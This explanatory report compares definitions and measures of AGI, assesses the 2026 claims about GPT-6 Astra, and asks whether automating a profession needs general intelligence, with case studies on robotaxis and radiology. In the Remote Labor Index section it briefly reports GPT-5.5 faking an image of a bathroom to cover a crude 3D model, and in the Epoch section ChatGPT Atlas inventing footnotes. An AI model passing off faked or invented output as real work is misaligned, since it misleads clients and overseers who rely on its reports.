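The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to prevent the development of AGI, so he needs a definition that picks out the systems he considers dangerous. Like Goertzel, he rejects "human-level", partly because people differ so much. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), each matching or exceeding top human ability. He argues that this combination makes people so effective and would allow machines to replace them wholesale. A system that lacks one of the three can still be very powerful, and he would like companies to build more of those.

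*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the fourth chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, also sorts AI systems into levels. General-purpose AI is the level above narrow AI and adapts to various tasks, including some it was not trained for. It is "human-competitive" if it performs at the level of an average person and "expert-competitive" if it does most tasks as well as an expert, with significant but limited autonomy. Aguirre classes OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 as human-competitive. He thinks o3, a later OpenAI model, might be expert-competitive with the right tools, at least in mathematics, programming and some sciences.

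The chapter defines full AGI as a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. No person can do that. Full AGI is closer to the combined ability of a large group of specialists, and a system could take over most office work without reaching it. The chapter also defines a separate class, Tool AI, for systems that support people and stay under their control. Aguirre's examples include advanced coding assistants. A Tool AI system can also be general-purpose, because the class is defined by purpose and control.

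### Grading by the length of the task

In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed grading systems by time. A t-AGI outperforms most experts at most kinds of cognitive work when each expert gets time t per task. A 1-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. A 1-minute AGI would also have to answer questions about a short text and do simple jobs on a computer. The tasks for a 1-hour AGI include exams, short articles, therapy and most tasks in white-collar jobs. The tasks for a 1-month AGI include founding a startup and writing a new operating system. Ngo thinks a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because nearly all longer projects can be split into parts that do not need the full context.

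Ngo judged in 2023 that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. He expected longer tasks to be harder for AI because people themselves struggle to stay coherent over long projects, and because a language model moves further from the situations in its training data as an episode goes on. Training on long tasks also takes more computation and calendar time.

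This scale holds breadth fixed at "most cognitive tasks" and varies the length of the tasks, so a narrow system such as AlphaGo does not qualify even as a 1-second AGI. The scale also differs from a time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate and may be measured in a single field, such as software. If a jagged system beats experts at a week of programming but loses to them at many other tasks that take a minute, its time horizon in software is a week, but it may not qualify as a 1-minute AGI.

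### The legal line in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that supply general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. To count as general-purpose, a model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for use in many other products. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, a model should count as having significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters (adjustable values) and has had a large amount of self-supervised training, such as predicting the next word.

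The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so it would qualify. A second threshold, 10^25 operations, in the EU's AI Act creates a presumption of "systemic risk" and brings stricter duties. This threshold identifies the most powerful general-purpose models, not a higher degree of generality.

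The Commission treats the lower threshold as an indication only, and its guidelines give examples of large models that fall outside the definition. One model, which only transcribes speech, generates language and may exceed the compute threshold, but it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Others play chess or video games, or model the weather. Computation alone is thus a poor sign of generality, since a company can also use large amounts of it to build a narrow model. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay duties on high-risk systems, but did not propose changing the definition of a general-purpose model.

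### Four systems on five scales

The table applies the scales to AlphaZero, AlphaFold (a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence), a Waymo driverless taxi and a coding agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from a scale's definitions or its examples of similar systems. The scales' creators made the other placements.

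| Scale | AlphaZero | AlphaFold | Waymo taxi | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman, narrow | Superhuman, narrow | Competent or higher, narrow* | Emerging or Competent, general* |
| G.0 to G.5 | G.1* | G.1* | G.2 | G.3, possibly G.4* |
| Aguirre's types | Narrow* | Narrow | Narrow, with high autonomy* | Expert-competitive in some fields; also Tool AI if people keep control* |
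| t-AGI | Not on the scale* | Not on the scale* | Not on the scale* | At least 1 minute; 1 hour uncertain* |
| EU AI Act | Outside* | Outside* | Outside* | Underlying model inside* |

A trained AlphaZero network belongs at G.1, but AlphaZero's learning procedure would fit G.2. Aguirre's chapter lists chess programs as narrow but MuZero as general-purpose. The two labels are consistent only if "chess program" means a finished player and "MuZero" means a learning procedure.

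AlphaFold is clearly narrow, but its autonomy is harder to grade. Morris and colleagues use protein folding as an example of the second-highest level on their autonomy scale, "AI as an Expert", where the AI drives the work while people guide it or do some subtasks. But AlphaFold does nothing until a researcher supplies a sequence. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, it would probably get only A.1, the level for a system that automates a single task. The ratings differ because Morris and colleagues grade systems by who does the central part of the work, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade them by how far they can act without direction.

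Two columns are too few to distinguish the Waymo taxi's breadth from AlphaZero's, and only the G scale does so. The taxi's performance level is also uncertain, because Morris and colleagues discuss cars that can drive anywhere, while Waymo's taxis serve only certain areas. It has no place on Ngo's scale, because even perfect driving would contribute almost nothing to "most cognitive tasks". Aguirre's three properties describe it best. It has high autonomy and is good at its job, but its scope is limited, so it is a long way from AGI.

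Customers may buy a coding agent for one profession, but the model inside it can do much more. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports OpenAI's claims that Astra can fill out forms, research a topic, work in a spreadsheet, build a website and troubleshoot software, largely on its own once it has a goal. On the G scale this is at least G.3. On the Levels of AGI grid the agent belongs in the general column, where its weaker tasks limit its level. It might outperform most professional programmers and still be rated Emerging if it fell short of skilled adults at most other kinds of work.

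Ngo's scale is hard to apply to this kind of agent for the same reason. Current models can easily do most of the tasks he lists for a 1-minute AGI. His 1-hour list combines exam problems, at which they excel, with therapy and online errands, for which there are few good comparisons with experts. The EU's line is the easiest to apply because it depends on the model, regardless of what the customer bought it for. If a company restricted its agent to programming questions, the underlying model could still be general-purpose.

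### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Goldstuck in *AI is now superior to humans*. When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left them to decide whether Astra qualified, but said he personally thought it did. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". Business Standard points out that OpenAI's launch materials do not make that claim.

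AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. By some definitions, AGI had arrived years before they claimed it. Agüera y Arcas still holds that it began with language models, because predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that the resulting abilities are open-ended. If Brockman meant the definition in OpenAI's charter, however, Astra would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI's own figures are some way from showing that. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows.

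#### Two scores on one test

The most impressive evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest in the series of puzzle sets that Chollet started. It puts a system into small turn-based games it has never seen, without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two top scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, from different harnesses, the software that passes each state of the game to the model and returns the model's move.

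With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

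| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory therefore mattered far more than effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrects a comparison it had run itself. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that same harness, which is still a very large improvement.

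Later in the autumn, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported a criticism that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. This criticism does not describe the ARC-AGI-3 result well, because the adapter changes what the model remembers and does not give it hints about the games. OpenAI had also made the same case for Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so it did not first raise the issue to promote Astra. In one game, Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed histories, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

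The Standard harness score is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter score is a better guide to what Astra can do with the memory features its developer built for it. A person playing the games would also remember her earlier reasoning without writing it down, so it seems odd to regard the adapter's higher score as cheating.

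The adapter runs also produced the best evidence that Astra can learn quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency even after AI systems could finish the games. The result is strong evidence against the view that language models can only do kinds of tasks they have seen before.

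Astra's result on the games is weaker evidence of breadth. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which is not true of dealing with clients, patients or colleagues. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games test only a small part of that range. When it launched the test, ARC Prize said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

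#### What outside assessors concluded

The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to one in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The list includes ten tasks chosen by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. For some of the tests, including the imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. The Society also refused to credit Astra with a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, because OpenAI said a more capable internal model had produced it. Astra had only helped formalise and verify the proof.

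Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the Society's conclusion that the published evidence does not yet establish that Astra is AGI. It could still be one, since many of the tests have not been run. Marcus is more negative. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he says Astra falls short of conventional definitions and that good results on particular benchmarks do not show general ability.

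The research firm Forrester disagrees and calls Astra an early form of "competent AGI", Diario TI reports. Forrester's analysts cite the model's ability to learn, collaborate and build tools, but concede that it learns only within a session, collaborates unreliably and needs close supervision. The phrase resembles the name of level 2 in the Levels of AGI grid, but Forrester uses its own criteria and does not claim that Astra matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.

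Some of the remaining disagreement is about how a general intelligence should get its abilities. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser spoke to Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher who thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better despite having read less. On that view, no list of Astra's skills could settle whether it is generally intelligent. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. However, an AI that could do everything Goertzel can do, only faster, would meet most definitions of AGI.

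On the Levels of AGI grid, Astra is at least Emerging. Showing that it is Competent would require comparing it with skilled adults across most kinds of cognitive work. ARC-AGI-3 compares it with members of the public on unfamiliar games, and we cannot tell from a score of 59.3% on a set of professional tasks how many professionals would have done better.

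## Does automating a whole profession require general intelligence?

The Levels of AGI grid has no column for a system that can do all of a tax adviser's work and nothing else. Some people would say it doesn't need one, because any system that could do the whole job, including the unusual cases, would be an AGI.

Their argument goes like this:

1. Every occupation throws up cases that nobody foresaw.
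2. Handling these cases takes abilities that are not specific to the occupation, such as working out what a client really wants.
3. A system with those abilities could do other occupations too.
4. So a system that automates one whole occupation must be an AGI.

If the argument is sound, domain-general AI could do much of a profession's work, but never all of it. The first fully automated profession would then mean that AGI had arrived.

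### AI-complete problems

In the 1980s, AI researchers made a similar argument about individual problems. Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for a problem that only a system with general intelligence could solve. She modelled it on "NP-complete", a term for problems so closely linked that a fast method for one would yield a fast method for all the others. Erik Mueller's 1987 doctoral thesis, on programming a computer to daydream, claimed that AI problems were linked in the same way.

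Translation shows why the idea was attractive. In Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1960 example, a child finds his toy box, and "the box was in the pen". To tell that "pen" means a playpen here, a translator has to know that toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Almost any fact about the world might settle the meaning of some sentence, so it seemed that a perfect translator would have to know nearly everything.

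Researchers also suspected that recognising objects in pictures, driving a car and coping with unexpected circumstances in any practical task were AI-complete. Narrow systems then made great progress on several of these problems. Image classifiers learned to name the objects in photographs but could do nothing else. Dedicated translation networks made foreign web pages readable years before ChatGPT. Narrow image recognisers learned to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep programs out.

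These systems arguably solved only an easier version of each problem. A network that conveys the gist of a web page may still mistranslate a contract. But if "AI-complete" always refers to whatever version narrow systems have not yet managed, no evidence could count against the claim that a problem is AI-complete. Yampolskiy has proposed a stricter definition, which requires that people can solve the problem and that an efficient procedure can convert every other AI problem into it. Mathematicians have proved that analogous conversions exist for NP-complete problems, but translation and driving have no exact mathematical statement, so their AI-completeness has always been a conjecture.

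### How rare exceptions add up

Some occupations have no unforeseen cases that matter. Lift operators used to work the gates and stop the car level with each floor by hand. Push buttons, automatic levelling and interlocked doors automated the job without any intelligence.

The premise is much more plausible for the professions. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* (2026) describes a lawyer who is ready to settle a trust dispute between siblings when the client suddenly decides to go to court. The lawyer has to find a new strategy while looking after the client.

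Even rare surprises like this can cause trouble, because a working day can contain many cases. If a system handles each case with probability p, and the cases are independent, it handles all n cases with probability pⁿ. A system that handles 99% of cases has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of getting through a day of 100 cases. On nearly two days out of three, it meets at least one case it cannot handle. The table also shows the chance of getting through a year of 250 such days.

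| Share of cases handled | Chance of a day without exceptions | Chance of a year without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | Practically zero |
| 99.99% | 99% | 8% |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 98% |

Exceptions in real work are rarely independent. If one confused client causes ten in an afternoon, more of the other days have none, even though the total is the same.

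The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a single piece of work. Signal65, a commercial testing firm, reports that one model completes 98.6% of single jobs but only about 90% of five-step workflows for an IT professional. Compounding alone would lower the figure to 93%, and steps that require retrieving information account for the rest of the drop. An office that gave this model ten thousand single jobs a month would still need someone to catch about 140 failures.

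### Ways around the exceptions

An employer can pass the cases a system can't handle to a person. If the system handles 99 of every 100 cases, and the remaining one takes no longer than usual, one adviser can handle what is left of the work that used to occupy a hundred. Nearly all the jobs in the profession could disappear without AGI.

This only works well if the system can tell which cases it cannot handle. Otherwise somebody has to check everything, and checking is expensive. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, measured the cost on realistic professional tasks. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes, but its attempt beat the expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert reviews each attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt falls short, the expected time is:

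M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R is the review time, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the expert needs to do the task. The total for GPT-5 is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 works 90 times faster than the expert, but using it makes the whole process only 1.12 times faster.

Even at a 99% success rate, the total would still be about 118 minutes, nearly all of it spent on review. But if the system reliably flagged its own failures, the expert could ignore the other tasks and would spend an average of only 4 minutes per task. The calculation leaves out the harm from disastrous mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and the experts rated about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

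Employers can also redesign the work so that fewer exceptions arise. Supermarkets use barcodes, so scanners don't have to recognise products by sight. A tax authority that collects figures directly from banks and employers prevents many of the problems that people now pay advisers to sort out. Customers are harder to standardise. Barcodes do not help with angry shoppers, and divorcing couples have disputes that standard forms do not cover.

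The third way is to learn the exceptions from data. Suppose a profession has 10,000 kinds of exception, each of which occurs once in a million cases. Together they make up 1% of the work. An adviser who handles 2,000 cases a year would meet any particular kind about once in 500 years, so almost every exception would be new to them. A training set of 10 million cases would contain about ten examples of each kind, but one of 100,000 cases would contain no examples of about 90% of them. No amount of past data would include a kind of exception that has never occurred.

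Whether these methods defeat the argument depends on what counts as automating a whole profession. If one adviser in a hundred can be kept on to handle the exceptions, a system can automate the profession without being able to handle every case. If every adviser must be replaced, the system will still face some unforeseen cases and will need whatever abilities they require.

### Which abilities the exceptions require

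Handling a new situation does not necessarily require general abilities. A chess program constantly handles positions that nobody has seen before, using only its ability to play chess. Some of a profession's unusual cases, such as a rare drug interaction or an obscure clause in a tax treaty, likewise require only deeper knowledge of the field.

Others call for abilities that any job might use. The AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine as a small business, with control over prices and stock. According to The Argument, staff talked it into stocking tungsten cubes and got free goods by claiming to have discount codes. Claude's training had presumably covered far more about retail than most shopkeepers know, but it did not pursue profit consistently or question its customers' claims enough. The shop began to make money only after Anthropic added a second AI,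 acting as chief executive, to keep track of the goal.

The Argument also cites APEX, a set of tests of professional work. The latest models completed 78% of law tasks and 64% of finance tasks when the steps were fixed in advance. In a version that required agents to move between applications and complicated files, the best models succeeded only about 25% of the time, and their most common failure was losing track of the task. The two versions differ in other ways too, but the ability to keep track of a goal is plainly not specific to law or finance.

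Inferring that a system with such abilities could also do other occupations is a further step, and Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) take a version of it in *Remote Labor Index*. They expect AI to differ from electronic calculators, which replaced the people who did sums for a living but could not do the other jobs those people retrained for. In their view, a system that automated all current remote work, without merely being fitted to those tasks, would probably have many of the general cognitive skills that people have, and could take on new jobs as they arose.

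The argument that automation requires general intelligence is reasonable for all remote work but much less convincing for one profession. A tax adviser's work requires language, arithmetic, planning and some judgement of people, but not the ability to edit a film or calm a frightened child. A system that automated tax advice would also lack other professions' knowledge, just as an adviser with excellent judgement cannot practise medicine without years of study. If its weights were fixed, it could not acquire that knowledge without its developers' help. It would have a head start in related professions but would still be far from able to do roughly everything people can.

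### Two ways of dividing up domains

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "domain", which can mean a field of work, such as tax, medicine or haulage, or a kind of ability, such as language, planning, vision or judgement of people. A system can be narrow in one sense and broad in the other.

| | Few kinds of ability | Many kinds of ability |
|---|---|---|
| **One field of work** | A chess program | A system that does all of a tax adviser's work |
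| **Many fields of work** | A speech transcriber used in courts, hospitals and newsrooms | A general-purpose agent |

The tax system produces only returns, letters and advice, but to do so it has to understand rambling e-mails, plan around deadlines and notice when a client is avoiding a question. People who agree about everything it can do will still call it narrow if they divide domains by field, or broad if they divide them by ability. The argument for AGI switches from dividing by ability to dividing by field. It shows at most that the system needs many kinds of ability, and that doesn't imply the system could work in every field.

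A system built for one job also differs from a general-purpose model that a firm uses for one job. If an accountancy firm gave a general-purpose model access to its files and the model ended up doing all the firm's work, this would show that a broad model is sufficient for accountancy, but not that its breadth is necessary. A smaller system trained only for accountancy might have managed too. Researchers could test this by removing abilities from the model until its work got worse, or by building the smaller system and checking whether it did the work as well.

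If general-purpose models are the first to automate a profession, other professions may follow quickly, even if the first did not require such a general system. The firm's model could start work in an insurance office the following week with new instructions and different files, while a purpose-built system would need to be retrained or replaced.

### From tasks to jobs

Benchmarks of professional work give some idea of how far today's general-purpose models are from doing a whole job. For GDPval, OpenAI chose 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. On 220 of these tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. In the original results, from October 2025, experts rated the best model, Claude Opus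 4.1, as good as or better than the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI.

AI agents score far lower on the Remote Labor Index (RLI). The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5. Three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent's automation rate, the share of projects that pass, was 2.5% in October 2025 and about 4% in February 2026, when the top GDPval score was 74%.

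The newest results are much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives automation rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (about 38 of the 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. In July, Import AI (2026) reported an earlier figure of 16.1% for the best system. Part of the improvement may come from more generous conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a budget of $30 per project in the original tests, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a second agent that criticised its drafts. Opus 4.8 had a similar setup with a $50 budget and scored about half as much, so the model matters too.

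On the RLI, models' success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects take people longer. Current models finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take people hours, but they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The RLI covers a wider mix of media, and its pattern resembles the patchy system in Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' account of generality, a system that fails at some kinds of task whatever their difficulty.

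Many of the failures come from a lack of broad abilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often could not check their work and fix mistakes, especially when checking required viewing a building in 3D or playing a game. The Center for AI Safety later found that agents were too optimistic about their own work. An AI judge it tried passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Systems that judge work this badly cannot yet be relied on to hand the right exceptions to a person.

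### What the benchmarks leave out

Brand and Burnham expect progress on the GDPval and RLI benchmarks to make AI more useful, but they argue that even a near-perfect score would not show that AI can do a whole job. Each task comes with all the necessary information and a clear description of what the client wants, and the system produces one set of files without being able to ask questions or respond to feedback. They expect systems that score highly to change professional jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with people doing less of the work themselves and more planning, delegating and checking.

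The papers introducing the benchmarks acknowledge much of this. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or on communication between people, and the RLI excludes projects that involve dealing with a client or working in a team. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 shorter instructions that did not explain where to find data or how to approach the problem, it performed worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The benchmarks therefore exclude many of the unforeseen cases on which the argument for AGI depends, so a high score cannot show that a system would cope with them.

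Epoch AI's newsletter *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes a second criticism, that GDPval has failed as an early indicator of automation because models reached parity with experts while the economic effects of AI remained small. The small effects are weaker evidence than they sound, because firms may be slow to adopt AI even where it works well, just as they took decades to reorganise around electricity.

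The newsletter's experiment is more informative because it tested agents on ordinary software and real working habits, which GDPval leaves out. Its writer gave AI agents three tasks from his own job. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of its predictions were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about forty comments the draft still had so many small faults that he would have preferred to start again. The third task, which takes him about two tedious hours, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text to one site but invented the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Three tasks chosen by one person are weak evidence about other jobs, and stronger models have appeared since.

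He gave AI a roughly even chance of managing the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by late 2028 or early 2029, but he did not expect to lose his job by then. If AI became better at preparing questions for Epoch's podcast, for example, the staff would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. A profession's tasks change as machines take some of them over, so a system that mastered the old tasks might still be unable to do the job. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and offering larger budgets for AI-related projects. Most of the dated projects in the RLI are up to five years old, so even a perfect score would partly measure work freelancers used to do.

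## Four professions compared: driving, radiology, translation and software engineering

Driving, radiology, translation and software engineering have long been targets for automation, and each offers evidence beyond benchmark results. Developers took different approaches. Waymo built a specialised system for driving. Companies sell radiologists many separate tools, most of which look for one or a few problems. Translation relied on dedicated systems until general-purpose models overtook them. For software engineering, AI companies trained general-purpose models with particular emphasis on programming.

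### Driving

Driverless taxis have spread much more slowly than some forecasts predicted. Digital Journal describes earlier predictions that robotaxis would be widespread as early as 2018, and in April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million of them on the road the next year. Machine-learning researchers were more cautious. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, their median forecast was that AI would drive trucks better than people by 2027.

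Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars are at Level 4 on the standard scale of driving automation. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). A Level 5 car, which does not exist yet, would drive under all conditions.

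One of those conditions is location. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo expands by adding areas. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one such addition in October, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area.

Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, across 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The fleet has about 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, though Hubbard (2026) notes in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that they had no passenger for nearly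 half their miles.

This is still a tiny share of all driving. People in the United States drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles a week, or roughly one mile in every 14,000.

#### How safe the cars are

Waymo compares its cars with people driving passenger vehicles in the same cities. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for people. They were in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. The human figures are adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and the figure for injury crashes is also adjusted for crashes not reported to the police.

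Waymo has a stake in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found much the same in older data. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

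Neither study settles whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the rough US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, too few for a firm comparison. Infobae also reports the objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the advantage may come from good sensors and automatic braking.

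Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have had the most trouble. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it could show that its cars handle such situations, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over the same fault, and about 3,000 in December 2025 because some had passed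 stopped school buses.

#### The people behind the cars

When a Waymo car encounters something it cannot interpret, it sends a question to a remote agent, who looks at the scene and gives advice that the car may accept or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of agents on duty at about 70 in February, when the company had 3,000 cars and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so the average ride can take up at most 1.8 minutes of an agent's time. The true figure must be lower, because agents also wait for requests and deal with the aftermath of crashes.

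*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, records that all seven companies he wrote to refused to disclose how often their cars request remote help. Half of Waymo's agents work abroad, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo told Markey that its staff have never driven the cars remotely on US roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). However, federal investigators found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

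Remote help is useless if the car does not detect that it needs it. A car that stops at a confusing junction and requests help delays its passengers briefly, but the cars on Route 101 drove into the construction zone without requesting any.

People still clean, charge and repair driverless cars. Waymo's co-chief executive told Fortune (2026) that driverless fleets would create jobs in operations and maintenance. But no one takes over some of a taxi driver's work, such as lifting a suitcase or helping a frail passenger to the door. Leah Kaplan, who worked on a George Washington University study of the subject, says in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that this part of the job is easy to forget.

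About 1.5 million Americans earn income from driving taxis or rideshare cars, according to Digital Journal. Robotaxis have not replaced many of these drivers, but they may be reducing their earnings. The Rideshare Guy cites data from the analytics firm Gridwise showing that drivers' hourly pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% over a year in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix, while it rose by 1.0% in markets without robotaxis. Quartz, also citing Gridwise, reports that drivers in five robotaxi areas completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour. These figures are consistent with Waymo taking customers, but the robotaxi cities differ from other markets in other ways, so Gridwise's comparison does not isolate the cause.

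### Radiology

Radiologists use X-rays and other scans to diagnose patients. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 AI products for radiology, about three-quarters of the medical AI products on its list. A typical product looks for one condition on one kind of scan, such as bleeding on a CT scan of the head. Some are broader. Annalise, an Australian company, sells software that looks for 124 findings on a chest X-ray. But the total is a poor measure of how much of the job AI can do, because many products look for the same few conditions. A hospital that wanted to cover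 everything a radiologist might notice would have to buy dozens of them and would still have gaps.

The best evidence that such a tool can save work comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which AI first scored the images for risk, one radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second read only the riskiest. The AI procedure cut the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers. Results published in early 2026 showed no increase in cancers that turned up between screenings. An increase would have suggested that the AI was missing dangerous tumours.

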